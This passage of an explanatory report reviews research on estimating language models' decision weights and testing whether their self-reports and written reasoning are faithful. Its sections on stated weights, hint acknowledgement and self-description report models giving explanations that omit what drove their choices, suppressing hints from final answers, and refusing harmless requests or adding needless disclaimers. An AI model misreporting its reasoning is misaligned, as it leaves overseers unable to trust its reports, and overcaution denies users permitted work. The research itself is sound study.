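An earlier study did have human data for comparison. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, repeated a well-known experiment by the political scientists Hainmueller and Hopkins, in which people played the part of US immigration officials and chose between pairs of applicants. The applicants varied in nine attributes, including education, profession, command of English and country of origin. Mao and Zhao generated 10,000 random pairs and gave them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (the versions of November 2023 and April 2024). They then fitted a logit model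 to each model's choices and to the original human ones. Some of the coefficients were:

| Comparison | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job contract, rather than planning to look for work | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| Doctor, rather than janitor | 0.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 |
| Used an interpreter, rather than speaking fluent English | −0.84 | −2.01 | −1.96 |
| Man, rather than woman | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
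| From Iraq, rather than India | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

If two applicants differed only in that one had a job contract and the other planned to look for work, these coefficients imply that GPT-4 would choose the one with the contract 99 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 91 per cent and people 65 per cent.

GPT-4's coefficient for a contract is seven times that of people, but part of this difference may come from more consistent choices, which also raise the coefficients in a logit model. The human choices come from many people who disagree, and pooling them makes every coefficient smaller. Ratios within a column are safer to compare. For people, a contract counts about 0.8 times as much as being a doctor rather than a janitor, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 1.6 times for GPT-4. By this measure, GPT-4's weight on a contract is about twice that of people.

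Mao and Zhao correctly report that the models did not share people's bias against Iraqi applicants, but GPT-4's coefficient shows a statistically significant preference for Iraqis over Indians. Fitted weights can therefore reveal a bias in a direction nobody was looking for. Both models also favoured women, more strongly than people did.

The paper's larger claim is that both language models, like people, choose by maximising utility. Fitting a logit model can't show this, because the logit model assumes it. It treats every choice as an attempt to pick the option with the highest total utility, with some random error, and it would produce coefficients even if the chooser used a different rule. To support the claim, Mao and Zhao needed to show that a different kind of rule fitted the choices less well.

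Mao and Zhao write that GPT-4 almost categorically rejected applicants who had once entered the country illegally. This could reflect a very large weight, which enough good qualities would outweigh, or a veto, which nothing would. Pairing such applicants with others who are much worse in every other respect would show which it is. Mao and Zhao also did not estimate interactions between factors, although the models described several in separate conversations. GPT-3.5, for instance, treated earlier visits to the United States as a reason to doubt an applicant who claimed to be fleeing persecution.

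### Judges that see the same things and choose differently

When two models disagree about which option is better, they may have scored the options differently or weighted the criteria differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes, which they call perception and prioritisation. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers to the same questions from public datasets and had 21 language models say which answer in each pair was better. In separate prompts, each model also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They ran each attribute comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, for a total of 182.7 million prompts.

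Two models chose mostly by the order in which the answers appeared, so the main comparison leaves them out. Any two of the remaining 19 models agreed on 91.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons when they preferred the same answer, and on 85.9 per cent even when they preferred different answers. In one case, 8 models preferred one home workout plan and 11 preferred another. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the first more insightful.

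Cao and colleagues call this a "hidden consensus", but the average overstates how much the judges agree. It includes only comparisons where both judges gave the same answer in both orders, which removes many doubtful cases. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges from the full set of 21 chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2 per cent of the time about which answer was more factually accurate, and 66.0 per cent about which had the more correct final answer.

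To estimate the weights, the researchers fitted a logit model that predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute comparisons. The fitted weights predicted about 82 per cent of the choices. They were also reproducible, with a reliability of between 0.911 and 0.986 for each judge when the researchers split the data in half and fitted each half separately. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.609. Gemma-4-31B, for example, weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

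Judges' weights might differ only because the judges compared the attributes differently. The researchers therefore refitted all the judges using one shared set of attribute comparisons, and the average correlation was still only 0.575. Even when two judges agreed on every attribute that both had compared consistently, and there were at least 20 of these, they chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time.

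This is good evidence that judges differ in something besides which answer they think is clearer or more correct, but weaker evidence that they differ in their weights. The attribute comparisons record only which answer has more of a quality, not how much more. Two judges may agree that one plan is more specific, while one sees a slight difference and the other a large one, which in a weighted sum is a difference in scores, not weights.

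The 87 attributes also come from existing answers, in which many qualities occur together, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues varied theirs independently. Detailed answers are usually long, so a weight on detail may partly reflect a preference for length. Splitting the data in half doesn't test for this, because detail and length occur together in both halves. Cao and colleagues say their weights describe "the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

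Fitted weights can be useful even if they do not accurately describe the model. In a further experiment, the researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons but replaced its overall choice with a weighted sum of those comparisons, with weights fitted to the verdicts supplied with each dataset. Average agreement with the verdicts on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved.

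Listing the six most important attributes in the prompt made all four judges tested more accurate, but it didn't reliably give them the intended weights. On a measure where 100 means a perfect match with the target weights, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 58.9 to 54.2, while the other three judges moved closer to the target. The original attribute comparisons became worse at predicting all four judges' choices. Naming the criteria in a prompt can therefore improve a model's decisions while making its weights harder to describe.

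### Other prompts, other weights

Fitted weights describe only the prompt and attribute ranges tested. Hoffmann and colleagues tested one, five and nine years of experience, so their results can't show how many points a candidate with four years would lose. They also ran a smaller test in which Gemini ranked three profiles at a time. Skills then became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation lost much of their weight, and names and education gained some. The paper prints the same prompt for this test as for single scores, so it is unclear how the researchers asked for a ranking. A woman's name made no difference to developers' scores, but it significantly lowered scores for a different job, writing web pages that rank well in search engines.

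A criterion that has almost no weight under one prompt can gain weight under another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed only in names suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told them not to discriminate. In a simple prompt, race made almost no difference to who got an interview. When they added details about the employer from Meta's public careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates more often than white ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

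An auditor who used only the simple prompt would have reported that race had no weight. The finding would have been correct for that prompt, but an employer's real prompt is likely to contain the kind of detail that changed the result.

Weights don't carry over reliably from one model to another either. Hung and colleagues repeated six published conjoint studies, including the one on immigration, replacing the human participants with five models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The models sometimes estimated the direction of an effect correctly, but often missed its size and the differences between groups of people. Their estimates also varied from model to model, so a company that switches models would need to repeat the experiment.

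Researchers can at least check their estimates of a model's weights when they have set those weights themselves. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models to choose on behalf of imaginary agents with fixed weights, then estimated those weights from new choices, mainly to test whether the models could report them.

### Looking inside the network

All these experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. In principle, researchers could also look for the criterion weights in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, but very little work of this kind exists. No published study appears to read a full set of criterion weights from activations, or to change one weight by a chosen amount while leaving the others alone. The closest studies remove the influence of a single attribute or shift a single trait.

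Karvonen and Marks did the first of these in four open models, where they could get at the activations. They gave each model many short texts about people of two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the activations vary with race. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model was reading a CV, they changed each activation v to

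v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

The product v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The formula replaces that value with the midpoint, so the activation no longer indicates either group along u, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. (The researchers also rescaled the activations first and treated gender in the same way.)

Before the change, Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points when the prompt included the details from Meta. Afterwards, the gap was below 2.5 points for all four models in every test. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using explicit statements and names in a separate set of invented scenarios. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

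In effect, this sets the weight of race close to zero. It doesn't show what the weight was before, or how the model balances experience against skills. Race is also an easier case because the right weight is zero. A buyer who wants quality to count for 0.648 of the total must set a weight to a particular value, which is harder than removing it.

Earlier work suggests that such directions may not always transfer so well. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), Nguyen and Tan found a representation of race in the activations of a small Gemma model. The best layer for finding it was layer 10 for university admissions and layer 12 for hiring. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan's method removed about half the bias and generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

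Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, come closer to adjusting a trade-off. They had Llama-3.3-70B choose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning a different amount or nothing. They then looked for signs of risk-taking in its activations using a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect a trait, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features that people can label. Pushing the activations in the direction either method found made the model more willing to gamble, so it changed how much weight the model gave a possible gain relative to certainty. Both methods often worked better than telling the model to be a risk-taker, though the advantage shrank against more elaborate prompts. The experiment covers only one trait in a choice with two considerations, which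 is much simpler than a decision with ten criteria.

A probe alone would not be enough to measure a weight because, as *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a probe can detect information that plays no part in the model's decision. For example, a model's activations may encode that a supplier is slow even if that information does not affect its answer. Changing the activations is a better test because it shows whether the answer changes too. Researchers could connect this with weights by running a factorial experiment before and after altering the direction for one criterion, then checking whether the fitted weight for that criterion changed while the others stayed the same. They would need an open model. A company that rents a closed model usually has no access to its activations and has to rely on experiments with the model's answers.

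## Do models report their own weights truthfully?

Asking a model which criteria mattered is much easier than estimating its weights from hundreds or thousands of answers. Most chatbots answer fluently, but the reason they give may not be why they made the choice. Suppose a model picks Supplier B and explains that B makes better parts. B scores 8 for quality and A scores 6, so the explanation is plausible. But the model might have picked B because it came first in the prompt, and it could still have given the same explanation.

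*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, whereas a plausible explanation only has to convince the reader. People's explanations aren't always faithful either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes psychology experiments, published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices.

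Researchers test a model's explanations in two main ways. They compare the weights it states with the weights fitted to its choices, or they change one fact in the question and see whether the choice and the explanation both change.

### Comparing stated and fitted weights

Plunkett and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Self-Interpretability*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (the August and July 2024 versions, respectively) new preferences and then tested whether the models could report them. They invented 100 decision makers, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, where a negative weight means that less is better. Macbeth preferred whichever flat had the higher weighted sum.

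The researchers fine-tuned the models on 50 choices for each decision maker, or 5,000 in all. These examples showed the options and the preferred one, but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision maker, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well.

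To obtain the stated weights, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and told them to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, without revealing their choice. They averaged ten reports for each decision maker. The table shows the correlation between stated and fitted weights:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| New weights: original models' reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
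| New weights: after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New weights: after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing weights: before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing weights: after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The weights were random so that the models couldn't guess them. Normally, a model could report sensible weights for a flat without knowing anything about its own choices, because most people like space and light. But Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no help. The first row confirms this, as the original models' reports had almost no relation to the weights the fine-tuned models used. The fine-tuned models couldn't infer the weights from their own choices either, because each report came from a new conversation that contained none.

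The second round of training used correct reports for 50 of the decision makers. The researchers tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The training also helped with 100 new decision makers whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, which is closer to ordinary use. Here the models relied on their existing assumptions about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Common sense may help again, because the same assumptions can guide both the choice and the report.

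The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found for people was about 0.80, from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues. Other studies found people less accurate. The models reached between 0.40 and 0.54 before they were trained on correct reports, and came close to 0.80 only afterwards.

### What a correlation of 0.7 leaves wrong

A correlation of 0.7 across hundreds of weights can still mean serious errors in a single case. Suppose a model has these weights for choosing a flat:

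| | Floor area | Quiet | Natural light | Ceiling height | Monthly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 100 | 60 | 40 | −20 | −60 |
| Stated weight | 40 | 80 | 90 | 35 | −50 |

The two rows correlate at 0.71. Floor area affects the model's choices most, but the model reports that quiet and natural light count at least twice as much. It also reports a preference for high ceilings, though its choices slightly favour low ones. If one flat is better on floor area and another is better on light by the same amount, the stated weights predict the wrong choice.

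The correlation also combines accuracy about the direction of each weight with accuracy about its size. Suppose a model correctly reports whether more or less of each attribute is better, but picks a random number from 0 to 100 for how much it matters. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports will have a correlation of about 0.75 with them. A correlation of 0.74 therefore doesn't show that a model can report how much each attribute counts. The buyer needs that information, and already knows that high quality and low cost are good.

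The fitted weights also contain errors, because each set for the new preferences comes from only 50 choices. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from those errors, and the models' reports may be somewhat more accurate than the correlations suggest.

### Accurate reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection to report their weights. Training on choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences in a way that doesn't depend on the process that makes the choice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the study "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature", but they raise the same doubt, since a model might retrieve a stored fact about Macbeth as it might retrieve the capital of France.

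Accurate self-reports can have even simpler sources. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, language models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input did just as well, so the task did not require access to the activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could correctly report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. It did so by judging the style of the text it had written, which any reader of that text could also have done.

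The source of an accurate report matters to a buyer when circumstances change. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gemini weighted freelancers' skills and experience quite differently when it ranked three profiles than when it scored one. A stored description of its usual weights would not change with the prompt, so it could be accurate for scores and wrong for rankings.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, so that they could examine the networks. They saved the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, at different points in its training on choices. Early on, its fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with the fitted ones. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report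 its weights. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting. Two of them ended up with negative correlations between stated and fitted weights, so their reports tended to be the reverse of what they did.

The position of the learned preferences in the network seems to affect how accurately a model reports them. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the accurate version relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one. They then took a smaller model whose reports had been poor and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate. The researchers suspect that the preferences must be available early enough for the later layers to put them into words.

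Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether the same parts of a network produce the choice and the report. For 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to each task. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports often share a cause with the choices, but the two groups' scores overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably. Some accurate models also had low similarity, and the researchers suggest that such a model may be a "correct confabulator", whose description is right but doesn't come from the process it describes.

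Training a model on correct reports could make that problem worse. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training could produce reports that bypassed the internal signals they were supposed to describe, and that intervening on the network during training corrected this. Although those signals were much simpler than a set of preferences, the result is a reason to change a model's weights after such training and check that its reports change too.

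### The reason for one decision

People usually want to know why a model made a particular choice, rather than what its weights are in general. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models report this truthfully, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products and named the attribute that had mattered most. Each option had a low, medium or high level on four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, and neither option dominated the other.

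The researchers fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 others. They defined the fitted driver as the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice. Each attribute's contribution was its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the attribute the model named was the fitted driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. If the levels were drawn evenly, the chosen option would usually be better on only one or two of the four attributes, so a model that named one of these at random would match the fitted driver roughly half the time.

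Many of the mismatches may be harmless. If safety and efficacy contributed almost equally, naming either is reasonable. The named attribute differed from the one that drove the choice 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, but only 11.0 per cent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. When the researchers included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models almost never named it.

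Freedman and Toni examined 314 cases in which the attribute a model named as driving its choice differed from the one indicated by its fitted weights. Removing the fitted driver from the prompt changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36.0 per cent of the time. The fitted weights were therefore the better guide, though the named attribute often had some influence too. These tests used small models, so they don't show how accurately the strongest models of late 2026 would explain their choices.

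### Changing one fact

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested models' explanations without asking for weights. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 decides which of two people is more qualified to be a nurse. One is an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other is a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time.

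None of the explanations mentioned gender. When the woman was 26, one explanation praised her problem-solving skills, and when she was 54, another praised her age and experience. Each argument is reasonable on its own, and the influence of gender showed only when the researchers compared the two sets of answers.

To apply this test more widely, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the facts in a question and then rewrite it with one fact changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version. The effect of a fact C is the average change in the model's answers:

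Effect(C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(answer | C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | original question) )

Here c′ is a new value of the fact, and P gives the probability of each answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the probabilities don't change and grows the more they change. The researchers also counted how often the explanations cited each fact as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these citation rates and the effects, so it is high if the model mostly cites the facts that change its answers.

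They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90 per cent intervals:

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any fact on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

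Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of income had therefore helped stop it from choosing either man, perhaps because of safety training. This improved the answer, but GPT-4o's explanation was incomplete because it left out the influence of income.

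The buyer could run the same kind of test by swapping the two suppliers' delivery times. This would measure the effect of delivery on that choice, not its weight. If one supplier were much better on quality, the swap might change nothing even if delivery had a substantial weight, so the test is more informative when the decision is close. The test also records only whether an explanation mentions a criterion. "B's quality outweighed its higher cost" would count as citing both quality and cost, but would not show how much of one the model had traded for the other.

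### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may omit things that influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in their prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Later models are trained specifically to reason at length, so the 2023 results are weak evidence about them.

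Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 per cent of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning does not indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

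Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 or early 2026. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Some models therefore acknowledge hints much more often than the two in the earlier study did. But Young has also shown that three methods of classifying the same answers can give rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

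A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. The counts alone can't show this, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, if a provider hides the reasoning, a rejected job candidate may never learn about a factor that the model discussed before it answered.

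Written reasoning can also mention the right factors without affecting the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Replacing it with incorrect reasoning had a larger effect, and changed more than half of every model's answers on one task. Models can therefore follow written reasoning, although they often reach the same answer without it.

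*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual steps of reasoning were necessary to a model's answer, and found large differences between models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. When the figure is low, a reader can't assume that a criterion in the text had any weight. The reasoning isn't necessarily false, though, because a model may be able to reach the answer to an easy question in several ways, so removing one step makes no difference.

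Models can give similar reasoning for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases where a model answered the same question differently and found that the reasoning stayed very similar until the final attribution. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly with its answer. If the buyer's model could write much the same analysis before choosing either A or B, the analysis would not explain why it chose B.

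### Broader self-descriptions

Some companies may prefer to ask a model general questions, such as whether it is cautious, before they trust it with a decision. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether models' answers match how they behave. Earlier studies had used personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch might only have meant that the questions didn't suit language models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave every item to each of the 25 models 30 times.

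The answers were highly consistent and fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of these responses for the same five traits. The correlation between a model's self-description and its human ratings averaged only 0.09. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness it was −0.14, although human raters and judge models largely agreed about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

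With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are uncertain; the 95 per cent interval for verbosity, for instance, includes zero. The low average doesn't contradict the higher correlations for stated weights, because Contreras compared different models on broad traits, while Plunkett and colleagues compared different weights within one model and asked about specific choices. A model might therefore report its weights for flats fairly accurately and still be wrong about whether it is more cautious than other models.

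The study also found a problem with using one model to check another's self-description. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was only just statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it holds up, a company relying only on judge models would conclude that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate, while people reading the same models' answers would mostly disagree.

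## Does splitting the decision into steps make it checkable?

A firm doesn't have to trust a model's account of its own weights if ordinary software calculates the ranking. People or models supply the scores and weights, the software stores them and calculates the weighted totals, and anyone with those numbers can repeat the calculation. In the supplier example, B beat A by 0.132 points. B gained 0.648 × 2 = 1.296 points for better quality, but lost 0.230 × 4 = 0.920 for its higher price and 0.122 × 2 = 0.244 for slower delivery. The buyer can also work out that A would have won if B's quality score had been below about 7.8.

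This explanation is faithful because those numbers produced the result. It covers only the last step, though, and the software would add up poorly judged scores just as accurately.

A model that writes out the same table and then names the winner itself offers no such guarantee. It may make an arithmetic error or change the method partway through, as ChatGPT did in the car purchase. It may also have chosen B from the descriptions of the suppliers without using the table, and a reader cannot rule this out just because the table and the winner match.

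### Changing one entry

To find out, the buyer can change one entry in the table and have the model finish its answer from there. Raising A's delivery score from 8 to 9 should leave B ahead, by 7.07 to 7.06. Raising it to 10 should put A ahead, by 7.18 to 7.07. A model that had already chosen B would name B both times. The test needs both a change that should alter the result and one that shouldn't, because a model might also switch its answer whenever an entry looks unusual.

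Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this test on 12 open models. They chose tasks in which a written record fully determines the answer. In one, the model marks six to eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In another, yes-or-no answers to smaller questions determine whether a claim is supported. In a third, the model traces the values of the variables in a short program, which determine its output. The researchers altered the record, placed it at the start of the model's reply as if the model had written it, and let the model add the final answer. The table shows how often the answer followed from the record:

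| Model | Chemistry: own record | Chemistry: altered | Fact-checking: own record | Fact-checking: altered | Program: own record | Program: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 71% | 72% | 41% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 86% | 85% | 60% | 66% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 77% | 81% | 74% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 83% | 45% | 12% | 74% | 17% |

These four models followed an altered chemistry checklist at least as often as they followed their own. A chemistry grade is hard to guess without adding up the checklist. In the other two tasks, a model can work out the answer directly from the claim or the program, and many answers did not follow the altered record. Choosing a supplier may be more like these tasks, since a model can judge the suppliers from their descriptions alone.

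Somov and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which counts a case only if the answer followed from the record both before and after the change. On these three tasks, this measure was on average around 20 percentage points lower than the share of cases where the answer followed from the model's own record. But it can never be higher than that share, and some of the gap is ordinary error. For Qwen3-32B's chemistry grades, the gap was 10 points even though the model followed altered checklists slightly more often than its own.

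Such errors are easy to overlook. In an example in the paper, Qwen3-8B marked four of eight statements as true and gave a grade of 6, and the paper describes the checklist as supporting that grade.

In a further test, the models had to pass the record to a small program that calculated the answer, and the gap usually fell below 3 points. The model then only had to copy the record correctly, and a system that reads the stored scores directly avoids that step too. Stronger instructions were much less dependable. When the prompt described the record as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", Qwen3-8B's result on the stricter measure rose from 52 to 63 per cent for chemistry but fell from 31 to 21 per cent for fact-checking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the strongest models of late 2026 may follow a table better.

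An outsider who can't alter anything can still compare a model's recorded verdicts with its recorded scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) introduced a measure of how well a judge model's overall verdicts follow from its own scores on each criterion. It fits two formulas to the scores, a weighted sum and a version that adds squares and interactions, and uses the better fit. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the R-squared ranged from 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so even the better formula left about 90 per cent of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts unexplained. Some of that may be randomness rather than hidden criteria, but either way the scores would explain the verdicts poorly.

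Letting software calculate the result removes this problem, but a model already biased toward B could still fill in scores that make B win. To detect this, the buyer would have to change a fact given to the model, such as A's delivery time, rather than an entry in the table, and check that only A's delivery score changes.

### Criteria from documents

Three systems published in 2026 leave the final calculation to software but divide the earlier steps differently. *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 20 documents on the subject. Software splits them into paragraphs, groups paragraphs with similar meanings and joins the groups into a tree. It then cuts the tree into branches, with a maximum at each level that is typically between five and nine. The language model reads the paragraphs in each branch, names the criterion they describe and checks that it belongs under the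 criterion above.

Several instances of the model, acting as experts, compare the criteria in pairs, and software takes the geometric mean of their answers. Another instance acts as leader and can add requirements, for example that safety must count at least three times as much as cost. The software then finds the weights that meet these requirements and minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ ( ln āᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) )²

Here āᵢⱼ is the experts' average comparison of criterion i with criterion j. The model scores each option from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and software calculates the weighted sums.

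The leader's requirements can change which supplier wins. Without them, the formula gives the same weights as the row geometric means in the first section, so the buyer's comparisons again produce 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122. If the leader requires cost to count at least half as much as quality, the weights become 0.580, 0.290 and 0.130, and Supplier A wins by 7.13 to 6.87. An outsider who saw only the final weights would not know that one instance of the model had reversed the panel's ranking, so the record has to include the leader's requirements.

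Wu and colleagues tested Doc2AHP with GPT-5.2 on six decisions about films, hotels and beers, each with 20 options. They scored the rankings with NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the best options appear near the top of the first five. In five of the six decisions, Doc2AHP beat the better of two other AHP systems by 0.016 to 0.024.

Doc2AHP's reported gains are weak evidence of an improvement. It scored 0.974 for family hotels in the main comparison and 0.993 in a later test of what each part contributed, a difference about as large as the gains themselves. In that later test, it scored 0.986 without the clustering and 0.977 without the step that makes the weights consistent, both higher than the full system's 0.974 in the main comparison. The paper also doesn't report how well GPT-5.2 does when asked to rank the options directly.

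All of Doc2AHP's matrices passed the consistency check, even with Llama-3.1-8B, but the optimisation makes that almost certain whatever the model answers.

### Weights from data

*Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) describes UniScore, a system in which the language model plays no part in setting the weights. A person chooses the criteria, and a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores each text from 1 to 5 on one criterion at a time. For Amazon reviews of software, the criteria are clear sentiment, expertise, specificity, consistency and length. A program, rather than the model, counts the words to measure length.

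To set the weights, the software takes the reviews with the most and the fewest "helpful" votes and compares the two groups' scores on each criterion. It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon distance:

d = √( ½·D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½·D_KL(Q ‖ M) )

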